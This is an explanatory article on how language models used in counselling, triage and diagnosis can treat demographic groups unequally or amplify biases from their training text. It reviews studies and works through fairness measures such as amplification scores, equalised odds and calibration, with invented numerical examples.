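# Bias amplification in language models used for counselling, and unequal treatment of demographic groups

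## What language models do in counselling, and what unequal treatment means there

Counselling is conversation meant to help a person with distress or a mental health problem, whether the helper is a professional, a volunteer, a peer or a computer program. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more of these programs have run on large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next word. The American Psychological Association, in *Discussing AI use in therapy*, tells clinicians that patients increasingly use chatbots for emotional support. Some services have also used language models in ways that clients (the people who seek help) may never notice.

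Researchers worry that a model may treat clients differently according to their race, gender, sexuality, age, income, religion, migration status or dialect. They also worry about bias amplification, in which a model's output shows a larger difference between demographic groups than its training text does.

### Five uses

The simplest use of a language model in counselling is to reply directly to a client. The client describes a problem to a general assistant or a wellbeing app, and nobody checks the reply before the client sees it. A Black client could get a less empathetic reply than a White client who wrote the same words. MIT News' *Study reveals AI chatbots can detect race* describes a similar finding from 2024, in which GPT-4's replies to Black and Asian posters on Reddit scored lower for empathy than its replies to White posters.

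A warm reply can also misidentify the cause of a client's distress. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added one sentence of self-description to the start of real posts about distress and suicidal thoughts. One of the writers had recently had surgery and was anxious about rent and a relationship. When the post opened with "I'm White", the model listed "financial worries" among the person's troubles. When it opened with "I'm an immigrant", the model wrote almost the same sentence but replaced the financial worries with "your immigration status". An immigrant who needed help with rent would have to correct the model first. The researchers call this distress attribution, which means that the reply presents a client's identity as a cause of the distress when the client hasn't said it is.

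Other systems draft replies for a human counsellor. In *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) studied one on a WhatsApp crisis hotline in India, where more than 200 counsellors had access to it and it supported over a million of their messages. A counsellor asks for a draft, then sends, edits or rejects it. In a sample of 94,209 messages, counsellors substantially edited the draft in 27,778. In the rest, they either sent it nearly unchanged or rejected it, and the published percentage combines the two. When counsellors edited a draft, they most often removed a question.

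Human review offers some protection, but a counsellor handling several chats sees each draft on its own and cannot easily notice that drafts for one group are colder. A Muslim client, for example, could receive a model's wrong guess about family pressure under the counsellor's name. Training data can also lead to unequal treatment. The system in *CARE* (2026) learned to suggest replies from past conversations on Sahar, a suicide-prevention chatline for Arabic and Hebrew speakers. If most of those conversations were in one language, suggestions for speakers of the other could be weaker.

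Several services in NHS Talking Therapies, England's public programme for depression and anxiety, use a commercial chatbot called Limbic Access on their websites for intake and triage, before counselling starts. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, co-written by some of the product's developers, describes how the chatbot collects contact, demographic and eligibility information, then gives the client standard questionnaires, including the PHQ-9, a nine-question measure of depression. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* describes how it also infers the most likely diagnoses and sends the clinical team a report with a risk level. If someone indicates suicidal intent, the chatbot directs them to emergency services and alerts the Talking Therapies service.

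At this stage, the risk to a group is that its cases will be missed. For example, if older men tend to describe depression as tiredness and bad sleep, and the system has mostly learned to look for sadness, it will miss more of their cases. Researchers have begun testing language models on the same kind of screening, using recorded interviews. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet characterised well how accuracy varies by sex, age and race.

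Researchers have mostly studied the use of language models to suggest a diagnosis or treatment, at least in the clinical literature. Lokadjaja, Kho and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, reviewed 41 studies of diagnosis, prognosis and decision support, 31 of which covered diagnosis. Only 13 of the 41 checked the model against clinicians' assessments of real patients; most relied on stand-ins such as exam questions, social media posts or vignettes (short written case descriptions). Unequal treatment could leave a client with the wrong diagnosis, or with a stronger drug than someone else with the same symptoms. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, gave models ambiguous cases with identical clinical details, and the models suggested major depression more often for Black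 patients than for White ones. A Black client with anorexia could therefore be treated for the wrong condition.

The last use is analysing or scoring transcripts. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, 2026) used language models to measure therapists' empathy, rapport and clients' negative emotion in about 2,000 hours of recorded therapy. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) used three models to rate how faithfully and competently therapists delivered the treatment manual in 420 real sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, a job that often takes a trained expert longer than the session itself. These scores can harm clients even though clients never see them. If a model scores a dialect as flat or hostile, the record will misstate how clients who speak it feel. A therapist who rightly adapts the manual to a client's culture could also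 be rated lower for it and stop adapting it.

### How a model picks up a client's group

Developers make a language model in two broad stages. They first have the model predict each next word in a very large collection of text, typically web pages, books and forum posts, and adjust its internal numbers whenever it predicts badly. The model picks up grammar and facts because they improve its predictions, and it picks up stereotypes for the same reason if people have written them down often enough. *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models* notes that researchers warned early on that biases in human writing could carry over into models and grow.

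In the second stage, people compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they prefer. This is a large part of why a chatbot sounds polite and attentive, whereas the raw model might have continued a sad message with more sad text. It can also suppress open insults. It is less suited to catching unequal treatment, because a slightly cool reply looks acceptable to raters who don't see that another client got a warmer one for the same words. The model also picks up the raters' own tastes and blind spots at this stage.

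A model can treat demographic groups unequally only if it has some sign of who is writing. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four such signs. In one version of a question about sudden weight loss, a stored note gave the user's name as Tyrone, and in another the note stated that the user was a Black male. A third version put the question into African American Vernacular English ("I done had unexplained weight loss"). A fourth placed an old conversation before the question, for instance about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power.

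Cues can be subtler than these. The 2024 work on Reddit posts included phrases such as "a 32yo girl wearing my natural hair", which implies a race without naming one. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used five-turn conversations in which each turn contained one cue, such as a cultural reference, food or hobby, and the group was never named.

Models act on such hints without being asked to. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) ran 14,000 scripted conversations with three openly downloadable models, in which a simulated user asked for ordinary advice about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing friends. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the user's group from the model's internal numbers. All three models inferred the user's group from stereotyped topics alone, especially gender and race.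 For a number of groups, the inference persisted even when the user plainly stated otherwise. For example, a model could still represent a user as a woman after he introduced himself as a man and then talked about designing clothes.

Models do this without being instructed to because of how they are trained. They learn to predict text, and knowing who is speaking helps with that, so they learn to use clues about the speaker. If writing about immigrants often mentions visas and hardship, the words "I'm an immigrant" make a sentence about immigration status more likely in the reply, even when the rest of the message is about something else. This plausibly explains the reply about the rent, though nobody has traced that sentence back to its sources.

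The results of a test for unequal treatment depend heavily on which cue signals the user's group, such as a name, a dialect or a stated identity. Tonneau and colleagues sent three models 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice, measured how far each cue moved each answer from the answer without a cue, and correlated these shifts. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues shifted the answers in the same pattern. The correlation was about 0.84 between names and stated identities, but only about 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. The type of cue affected the pattern more than the user's race did. Switching the group from Black to White with the same type of cue gave a correlation of about 0.98, while different cues for the same group gave about 0.66. These were not counselling conversations, and the exact figures may not carry over. Still, two researchers could test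 the same model and disagree about which group it favours because one signals race by name and the other by dialect.

### When a difference is a bias

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in what they receive, or in how accurately a system judges them, whatever the cause. It is a bias when the person's need or situation does not justify it. Tonneau and colleagues chose only questions whose right answer cannot depend on race or gender, such as whether an employer has broken the law on overtime pay, so any gap between groups in the answers counts as bias.

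Cases in counselling are rarely this clear. Discrimination does cause distress, and a good counsellor would not ignore it. A model that gives a trans client the number of a trans helpline and other clients a general one treats them differently, but this is quite possibly good care. Goel and colleagues hold that a reply may acknowledge an identity the client has mentioned and ask whether it is related to the problem, but should not assert a link unless the client has made it. They add that an explanation without such evidence can still be true. Some clients might feel understood by it, which is one reason why ratings of warmth are an uncertain guide.

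Other differences are harder to classify. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) described the same 19 cases to 41 models in the voice of a clinician, a family member or the person affected. Many models answered the clinician like a consulting colleague and gave the other two simpler, more hedged advice. Some tailoring to the reader is reasonable, but the clinician in these prompts wrote in clipped chart style while the person affected misspelled words and dropped apostrophes. The models may therefore have been responding to spelling as well as role, and spelling tends to vary with schooling and income. Giving everyone the same answer can also be unfair. A screening tool that applies one rule to everybody can miss more cases in a group that describes its symptoms differently, so researchers also compare error rates between groups.

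Bias against demographic groups differs from stigma against a diagnosis, although news coverage often conflates them. In the Stanford-led study *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and four Llama models 72 vignettes of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or everyday troubles, varying the person's gender, race and education. They then asked the models questions from a US stigma survey, such as whether the model would work closely with the person. All but the smallest model gave significantly more stigmatising answers about schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than about depression. This result compares conditions, so it does not by itself show that any race or gender fared worse. The two problems can overlap, however, because American clinicians have long diagnosed schizophrenia more readily in Black patients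 than in White patients with similar symptoms. Stigma against schizophrenia would therefore fall more heavily on Black clients even if a model's answers did not depend on race.

### Three questions

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from confusing three questions: whether a model treats demographic groups differently, whether that difference is larger than the one in its training data, and whether it is larger than the difference in how human clinicians treat those groups.

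In a hypothetical example, a model recommends therapy to 70 per cent of White clients and 60 per cent of Black clients who describe the same symptoms. The 10-point gap means the model treats the two groups unequally. If the corresponding gap in the training text was 6 points, the model has amplified it. If clinicians faced with the same clients show a gap of 15 points, the model still treats the groups more equally than they do. All three statements can be true of one system, and a headline could fairly be based on any of them.

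The first question is the easiest to test. In a paired test, a researcher gives the model the same text twice, changing only the demographic cue, and compares the outputs. The second question requires a measurement of the training data, which most commercial developers do not release, and a formula for comparing that measurement with the output. Without these, a researcher who writes that a model amplifies bias may have shown only that the model is biased.

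The third requires judgements from clinicians on the same or closely similar cases. McCalla and colleagues did not predict a direction in advance, because models might reproduce, weaken or reverse the human pattern. On gender, they found a reversal. Clinicians have tended to overlook anorexia in men, but the models suggested it more often for male patients than for female ones. Even a model with a smaller disparity than the average clinician would still be a concern, because clinicians differ and a client can seek a second opinion, whereas everyone who consults the same model is subject to the same tendency.

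## How a bias in training text can grow, shrink or reverse

A language model's replies differ from its training text because developers choose how the model turns probabilities into words, raters reward some replies over others, and newer models learn partly from text that older ones wrote. Any of these steps can enlarge, shrink or reverse a difference between demographic groups that was in the text.

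### Measuring amplification

The standard formula comes from research on photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to label what people in pictures were doing and whether they were men or women. Women made up about 66 per cent of the people cooking in the training pictures. In new pictures, the model labelled 84 per cent of the cooks as women. The formula subtracts one share from the other:

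amplification = group's share in the model's output − group's share in the training data

For cooking, the amplification was 18 percentage points. It averaged 5 points across all activities that leaned towards one gender, but was higher, at about 7 points, for those where one gender already accounted for more than 70 per cent.

This model predicted both the activity and the person's gender, and the formula does not show which prediction was wrong. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed a result from a second set of pictures, in which keyboards had become more strongly linked with men. The link grew because the model predicted "man" too often in pictures with keyboards, even though it detected too few keyboards in pictures of men. They also found that the older formula gave misleading results on unbalanced data. Women appeared with ovens more often relative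 to their numbers, but the formula treated ovens as a male object because men, who outnumbered women by about 2.5 to 1 in these pictures, appeared in 56 per cent of those with an oven.

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement measures the two directions separately. Here P(x | y) means the share of cases with x among the cases with y:

group changes the prediction: P(model predicts label | group) − P(label in data | group)

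task changes the guessed group: P(model guesses group | label) − P(group in data | label)

A difference counts as positive if it is in the same direction as the bias already in the data. According to *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), a negative score means that the model weakens the bias in its data.

Both directions matter in counselling. A client's group can change the model's prediction, as when the model classifies a man's low mood as anger because he is a man. The task can also change the model's guess about the group, as when a mention of depression leads it to classify the client as a woman. A service can remove the second problem by never guessing a client's gender, but this does not fix the first.

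### Associations in the text

Training text about mental health contains people's habits of judgement as well as facts about illness. Straw and Callison-Burch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models*, give the example of clinicians who, faced with the same trauma symptoms, diagnose women with personality disorder and men with post-traumatic stress disorder. Their records seem to show that personality disorder is more common in women, and a model trained on them will learn the habit as if it were a fact.

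Straw and Callison-Burch looked for such associations in two sets of word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. Adding and subtracting these lists can complete an analogy. When they took the numbers for "depression", subtracted "British" and added "Irish", the nearest result was "alcoholism". Subtracting "White" and adding "Black" instead led to "undergone electroshock therapy".

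These results were an early warning, but they were weak measurements. The method always returns some nearest term, however loose the connection, and the researchers could not test for statistical significance. Some matches also fit no familiar stereotype. The closest diagnosis to "woman" was alcoholism, and the closest to "English" was schizoaffective disorder, with similarities of only about 0.1 on a scale that runs up to 1. Female family words were nearer to "innocent" than to "violent", but this result did not hold in larger versions of the same embeddings.

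Lin, Njoo and colleagues (2022), in *Gendered Mental Health Stigma in Masked Language Models*, ran a better controlled test on RoBERTa, an early language model that fills in blanks. They gave it sentences such as "___ takes medication for depression" and added up the probabilities of female and male words. Female words totalled 32 per cent and male words 19 per cent. The gap fell from 13 percentage points to 4 when the sentences were about physical illnesses instead, so most of it was specific to mental health. The mental health gap was widest in sentences about getting treatment, which matches the real pattern of men seeking less help than women.

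Lin and colleagues then tried two models with different training text. MentalRoBERTa, trained on Reddit posts about mental health, showed a gap of only 5 points. A model trained on clinical notes reversed the gap, with 14 per cent for male words and 10 per cent for female ones, though it did much the same for physical illnesses. Part of the explanation is that the Reddit model often filled the blank with "OP", short for "original poster", and the clinical one with "patient", neither of which has a gender. MentalRoBERTa also linked anger, blame and pity towards people with a mental illness more strongly with women than with men, so more specialised text reduced one bias and brought out others. Lin and colleagues did not count how often men and women appeared in any of the training texts, so their results show bias but cannot show whether the models amplified it.

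Nobody would now use these models as counsellors, and an association between words does not necessarily lead to a worse reply. Researchers have since turned to studying what chat models decide about a case, as McCalla and colleagues did with eating disorders. The newer work also suggests the associations depend on the language of the conversation. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models rated depression as more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when given the same information in English rather than Chinese. Earlier research had found a similar cultural difference in people.

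Some groups barely appear in the training text. Training rewards a model for predicting well on average, so mistakes about a small group add little to its total error. Suppose that 2 per cent of the accounts of depression in a training set come from people who describe it as pain and heaviness in the body. A model that misses all of them can still be right 98 per cent of the time. In the extreme case, Zhao and colleagues note, a classifier trained only for accuracy learns to give everyone the majority answer.

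The model then applies the majority's rule to everyone and misses more cases in the groups that supplied few examples. Straw and Callison-Burch found little sign that developers were checking for this. None of the 52 papers they reviewed on language technology in mental health reported results by demographic group.

### Choosing the likeliest output

Even a model that has learned its training text perfectly can exaggerate a bias when it writes. Suppose that 60 per cent of men's ambiguous accounts of low mood in the training text are labelled "anger" and 40 per cent "depression". The model learns these figures exactly and then has to label a new account.

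A model can choose a label by sampling, which means picking at random according to the probabilities. Over many accounts, it then writes "anger" 60 per cent of the time, the same share as in the training text. Developers often lower a setting called temperature to make a model's output more predictable. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, so the share of "anger" becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69 per cent. If the model always picks the most likely label, the share is 100 per cent, and no man with an ambiguous account receives the label "depression". By the first of Wang and Russakovsky's formulas, amplification is zero with sampling, about 9 percentage points at the lower temperature and 40 points when the model always picks the most likely label.

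Always choosing the most likely label is more accurate than sampling. If the labels in the text are correct, always answering "anger" is right 60 per cent of the time, while sampling is right only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) makes the same point with pictures of women who could be either doctors or nurses. If two-thirds of the women are nurses and nothing in the pictures helps tell them apart, the most accurate model labels all of them nurses.

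How the gap between groups changes depends on each group's starting rate. Suppose the training text labels 40 per cent of women's accounts "anger", against 60 per cent of men's. The gap is 20 points when the model samples at a temperature of 1, about 38 points at 0.5, and 100 points if the model always takes the most likely label. But if the figures are 60 per cent for women and 80 per cent for men, the gap grows only from 20 to 25 points at the lower temperature. It disappears if the model always takes the most likely label, because that label is "anger" for both groups. A paired test would show no disparity in that model, although the model would miss every case of depression among these accounts.

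### Tuning on raters' preferences

Tuning on human preferences changes the probabilities themselves. In the textbook version, it multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a factor that grows with the raters' approval, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. In the example, the model labels 40 per cent of men's ambiguous accounts and 60 per cent of women's as "depression" before tuning. If raters approve of a counsellor considering depression in men, and their approval doubles the weight of that label for men only, its share rises to 57 per cent for men and the gap almost closes. If the factor is four, the share rises to 73 per cent and the bias reverses.

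Raters who favour the label "depression" equally for everyone change the gap much less. Doubling the label's weight for both groups gives 57 per cent for men and 75 per cent for women, which narrows the gap from 20 points to 18. Equal preference is the more likely case, because raters do not see how the model treats other clients.

Safety tuning, which aims to stop harmful replies, may leave unequal judgements in place behind polite wording. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, put questions about childhood obesity to seven chatbots, including GPT-5.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. When the question mentioned no demographic group, none of the answers contained stigmatising language. The researchers then described two ten-year-olds as identical except for one trait and asked which child was at higher risk. The chatbots chose the child from the low-income household in 40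 of 42 decisions. Most also chose Black and Hispanic children over White children on most of the topics, which included sleep, diet and mental health. The polite wording and the unequal judgements came from different questions, so the study does not directly test safety tuning. The results do fit the researchers' argument that raters' preferences cannot reliably separate a social stereotype about risk from clinical evidence.

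Tuning can also make a model overemphasise identity. Raters may reward replies that acknowledge an immigrant's or a gay client's background, often for good reason. The tuned model may then discuss that background whenever a client mentions it, even when the client is asking about something else. Along with associations in the training text, this could explain the reply about immigration status that Goel and colleagues recorded.

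McCalla and colleagues' reversed result for anorexia also has more than one possible explanation. Tuning might have overcorrected for clinicians' neglect of men, or recent articles about that neglect might have led the model to associate "man" with "anorexia". To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to run the same test on a model before and after tuning, but commercial developers rarely release the untuned version.

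Instructions to the model raise a similar problem. *Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) presents arguments for two opposite instructions. Telling a model to ignore race, gender and age should make it fairer because it then judges without considering them, but telling it to take them into account may help it detect its own bias.

### Training on text that models wrote

Language models write a growing share of the text online, and developers also use them to generate text to train models on, including whole counselling sessions. If one model amplifies a bias in the text it writes, the next model trained on that text can start from the larger bias.

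Suppose the developer in the invented example discards the human text after training the first model and trains each new model only on the previous model's labels. The table tracks the share of men's ambiguous accounts labelled "anger".

| How the model picks a label | First model | After one retraining | After two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 84% | 96% |
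| Always the likeliest | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a temperature of 0.5, each model learns the previous model's exaggerated share and exaggerates it again. Sampling at a temperature of 1 keeps the share steady on average, but rare patterns can still disappear by chance. If no model-written account describes depression as bodily pain, the next model has no example to learn from. Researchers call this gradual loss of rare material "model collapse".

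Fresh human text slows the process and can stop it. Taori and Hashimoto analysed a loop in which the developer keeps all the old data and, in each round, adds m new examples that people labelled and k that the latest model labelled. They call δ the most by which a newly trained model's bias can differ from the bias in its own training data. They proved that, however many rounds follow, the average bias of the model's output will stay within

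(m + k) / m × δ

of the bias in the original human data, provided that δ does not grow as the data set does.

At a temperature of 0.5, δ in the invented example is about 15 points. If people label half of the new examples, the limit is twice that, or 30 points, so the share of "anger" rises from 60 per cent towards 90 per cent. If people label only a fifth of them, the limit is 75 points, which gives no protection. With sampling, δ is close to zero and the loop stays stable even when most of the new labels come from the model.

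Their experiments mostly followed this pattern. They used the same kind of pictures as Zhao and colleagues and chose activities in which about 70 per cent of the people were women. The first model labelled 90 per cent of these people as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 per cent if the model had labelled four-fifths of the new pictures, and 95 per cent if it had labelled half. For activities that leaned towards men, the share of people labelled as men also rose.

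Taori and Hashimoto also had GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, finish sentences taken from the web, and retrained it on the results. About 23 per cent of the human endings were toxic, meaning abusive or offensive, compared with 14.5 per cent of the first model's. With sampling, the model's share was unchanged after 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most likely sentence as a whole, it fell to 11.5 per cent, but the model also repeated itself far more, exceeding the predicted limit. The researchers had warned that this limit might not hold for language models used in this way.

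In newer work on language models, bias has both grown and levelled off. For *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. In each of five rounds, the model then rewrote the biographies, keeping the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of each, and was trained on its own versions. The researchers tested how often it recognised the true profession of men and of women, and combined the differences between the two into one score. The score rose from 13.2 to 19.4, even though humans had written about half of the text in each round. When each round started again from the same earlier model, the score ended at 17.9.

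In another version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. The gender score rose to 18.8 by the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model's result on a general knowledge test had dropped from 42 to 25 per cent, about what guessing would give, so the fall in the gender score is not good evidence that the model became fairer. The gender score also fluctuated between rounds. Wang and Russakovsky had found that models which differ only in the random numbers used to train them can be equally accurate but differ considerably in bias, so the general rise is more trustworthy than any single figure.

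In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) had a model write new instructions based on its earlier ones, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse", for three generations without retraining it. They started with sets of instructions that were low, medium or high in gender bias. On a measure based on word embeddings, the low set became more biased (from 0.080 to 0.109) and the high set less biased (from 0.273 to 0.203). The researchers interpret this as movement towards the model's natural level of bias.

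That interpretation may be right, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from one small model, and the high set was still well above the supposed resting level of 0.11 to 0.13 when the experiment ended. The medium set also became 24 per cent more biased on a second measure, which counted stereotyped pairs of pronouns and jobs, but 26 per cent less biased on the embedding measure.

### Larger than what?

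Whether a model amplifies bias depends on the baseline it is compared with. Wang and Russakovsky tested a model that fills in blanks in sentences about jobs, and measured how far the job changed the guessed pronoun relative to several baselines. The model scored +0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", +0.037 against Wikipedia, which was part of its training text, and −0.125 against the real American workforce in 2016. The same outputs could therefore be reported as showing that the model greatly amplifies gender bias, slightly amplifies it, or reduces it.

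Research on counselling could use at least four baselines: the training text, replies from peers (which Gabriel and colleagues used), clinicians' judgements, and the true rate of a condition in the population. The choice matters when judging RoBERTa's answers. About 63 per cent of the gendered words it chose for Lin and colleagues' sentences referred to women. That may be close to the medical records, because women receive more mental health diagnoses than men. But men are also underdiagnosed, so the figure could be too high compared with who is actually ill.

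True population rates can sometimes mislead. Children from poorer families have higher rates of obesity in many countries, so a chatbot that picks the poorer child as more likely to be obese is repeating a real pattern. But Wang and colleagues ruled out relying on this pattern by specifying in their question that all other conditions were equal. Similarly, a client who describes her symptoms in detail gives the model better evidence than the average for her group.

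Comparing a model with its training text has a different weakness, because it treats the text as the standard. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that a model can predict a label at different rates for men and women and still show no amplification, as long as the training data have the same difference. For example, Wang and Russakovsky found that COMPAS, a tool American courts have used to predict reoffending, showed almost no amplification between two racial groups but a large difference in false alarms.

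According to *DPA* (2024), which proposes an alternative, their own formula also has a flaw, because it gives a score of zero whenever the training data are balanced, however biased the model's predictions are. A developer who balances a training set and then reports zero amplification may therefore have learned nothing about whether the model is biased.

The strict test requires a count of how the training text describes men and women, or Black and White people, with similar problems. This is usually impossible for the chatbots that people actually use, because their training data are private. In Wang and colleagues' study, Western chatbots tended to say that rural children were at higher risk of obesity, while Chinese ones tended to choose urban children. Differences in training text could well explain this, but outsiders cannot check.

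Many writers use "amplification" more loosely. The introduction to *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, a review of how researchers document bias, states that language models amplify existing stereotypes. It also describes unjustified differences in simulated diagnoses and treatment plans, which are evidence of bias but not of amplification.

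## How unequal treatment is measured

To test a model for unequal treatment, a researcher chooses an outcome, decides how to indicate each client's group to the model, collects the model's outputs, has them rated, and checks whether the ratings differ between groups. A mistake at any of these steps can create a gap between groups or hide one.

### From a message to a number

The outcome may be something a program can check, such as whether a reply gives a crisis line, or something a rater has to judge, such as warmth. A model can do well on one outcome and badly on another, so a study that measures only one can miss a disparity. Goel and colleagues checked the same replies for refusals, recognition of suicide risk, crisis resources and distress attribution, and only distress attribution differed much between marginalised and majority groups.

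The choice of cue can reverse the result. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for legal advice, the model appeared to answer Black users more favourably than White users with some cues, and less favourably with others. A single first name can also hint at age and class. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an audit that used two names for each group, to separate the effect of a particular name from the effect of the group. Goel and colleagues also opened some posts with "I'm a student" or "I'm a teacher", to see how any self-description affects a reply.

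The researcher then collects the outputs, keeping the model version, temperature and instructions the same for every group. Goel and colleagues took 807 Reddit posts, wrote 16 versions of each and sent every version to each model under two sets of instructions, which produced 25,824 replies per model. They rated the replies, averaged the results for the nine marginalised identities and for the four majority ones, and compared the two averages within each post.

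### What each design can show

A paired test keeps the client's troubles identical in both versions, so they cannot explain a difference between the replies. This makes it the best design for showing that a demographic cue changes what a model writes. But the difference may come from the new wording and not from the group. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 per cent of its answers. When they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, it changed a statistically indistinguishable 14.1 per cent. They recommend comparing every demographic edit with a harmless rewording of about the same length.

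Counting changed answers can also miss a bias, because the count ignores direction. Suppose a harmless rewording of 1,000 cases moves 70 answers towards treatment and 70 away from it, while changing the client from a man to a woman moves 20 towards treatment and 120 away. Both edits change 14 per cent of the answers, but the gender edit leaves women with 100 fewer recommendations for treatment. Yang and colleagues therefore tested direction separately, and found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

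Paired tests are also artificial, because clients seldom open with "I'm Black" and many reveal their background gradually or through the way they write. Researchers can avoid this by comparing how a model replies to real messages from different groups. Gabriel and colleagues used 253 Reddit posts apparently by Black writers, 58 by Asian writers, 47 by White writers and 520 by writers of no identifiable race. Real messages include the differences in dialect and topic that a model would meet in practice.

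Comparing a model's replies to posts from different groups cannot easily show why the replies differ. If one group writes more often about practical problems and another about grief, a model may reply more warmly to the second group without reacting to race at all. Researchers can adjust for topic and severity, but only as far as they can measure them. The group labels may also be wrong. In one study, GPT-4 guessed each writer's race, and a co-author who checked 100 posts agreed with 94 per cent of its labels. The two could agree by both marking the race as unknown, so the figure is weaker evidence of accuracy on the posts to which GPT-4 did assign a race.

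Gabriel and colleagues also ran a paired test on GPT-4 and found much less variation between groups than with the real posts. The real posts may have differed in content, or the one phrase added in the paired test may have been too weak a cue, but neither design alone can distinguish between these explanations.

For screening and diagnosis, researchers can instead check a model's answers against known diagnoses and compare its error rates across groups. This shows directly whose illness the model misses, which neither of the other designs can do. The method does not work for ordinary replies, because no single reply is correct. It also depends on the diagnoses being right; if clinicians overlook depression in men, a model that copies them will appear accurate. Error rates also do not reveal the cause of a disparity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised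 Learning*, proved that different causes can produce the same pattern of groups, predictions and outcomes.

### Parity, equalised odds and calibration

Most of this work uses one or more of three formal measures. In the formulas below, Y = 1 means a client has the condition, Ŷ = 1 means the model flags the client, S is the model's risk score, and a and b are two demographic groups.

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

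P(Ŷ = 1 | group a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group b)

For a rating such as an empathy score, researchers compare the group averages instead, as Gabriel and colleagues did.

Equalised odds requires the same shares among people who have the condition (y = 1) and among people who don't (y = 0):

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, group a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, group b), for y = 0 and y = 1

When y = 1, this compares true positive rates, the shares of ill clients whom the model correctly flags. When y = 0, it compares false positive rates, the shares of clients who are not ill but whom the model flags anyway. Hardt and colleagues call the weaker requirement that covers only y = 1 "equal opportunity".

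Calibration within groups requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, group a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, group b) = s

Of the clients who receive a score of 30 per cent, 30 per cent should have the condition, whichever group they belong to.

A model can satisfy demographic parity and still serve one group much worse. In this invented example, a model screens 200 clients for depression.

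| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 100 | 100 |
| Clients with depression | 40 | 40 |
| Clients the model flags | 40 | 40 |
| Correct flags | 32 | 24 |
| Missed cases | 8 | 16 |
| False alarms | 8 | 16 |

The model flags 40 per cent of each group, so it satisfies parity. But its true positive rate is 80 per cent in group A and 60 per cent in group B, so it misses twice as many depressed clients in group B. It also sends twice as many healthy people in group B for an assessment they don't need. Hardt and colleagues note that this can easily happen when a model has had little training data from one group.

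A model that diagnoses everyone correctly can also violate parity. If depression is more common in one group, the model will flag a larger share of that group. Such a model always satisfies equalised odds.

Calibration has a different weakness, which is that a service using calibrated scores can still miss a larger share of depressed clients in one group than in another. Suppose the model gives every client either an 80 or a 20 per cent chance of being depressed. In group A, 50 clients get the high score, of whom 40 are depressed, and 50 get the low score, of whom 10 are depressed. In group B, 20 get the high score, of whom 16 are depressed, and 80 get the low score, of whom 16 are depressed. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. But if the service follows up only clients with high scores, it misses 10 of the 50 depressed clients in group A (20 per cent) and 16 of the 32 in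 group B (50 per cent).

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. They used a version of equalised odds that applies to scores. It requires clients with the condition to have the same average score, x, in both groups, and clients without it to have the same average score, y. If a share p of a group has the condition, the group's average score is px + (1 − p)y. Calibration requires this average to equal p, so

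px + (1 − p)y = p, which gives p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)

Both groups have the same x and y, so they must also have the same p, unless the model never makes a mistake, in which case x is 1 and y is 0. An imperfect model therefore cannot satisfy both calibration and this form of equalised odds if depression is more common in one group. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to satisfying both only if the groups' rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

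The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, was about which measure of fairness to use. Critics pointed out that its error rates differed between Black and White defendants, and its defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

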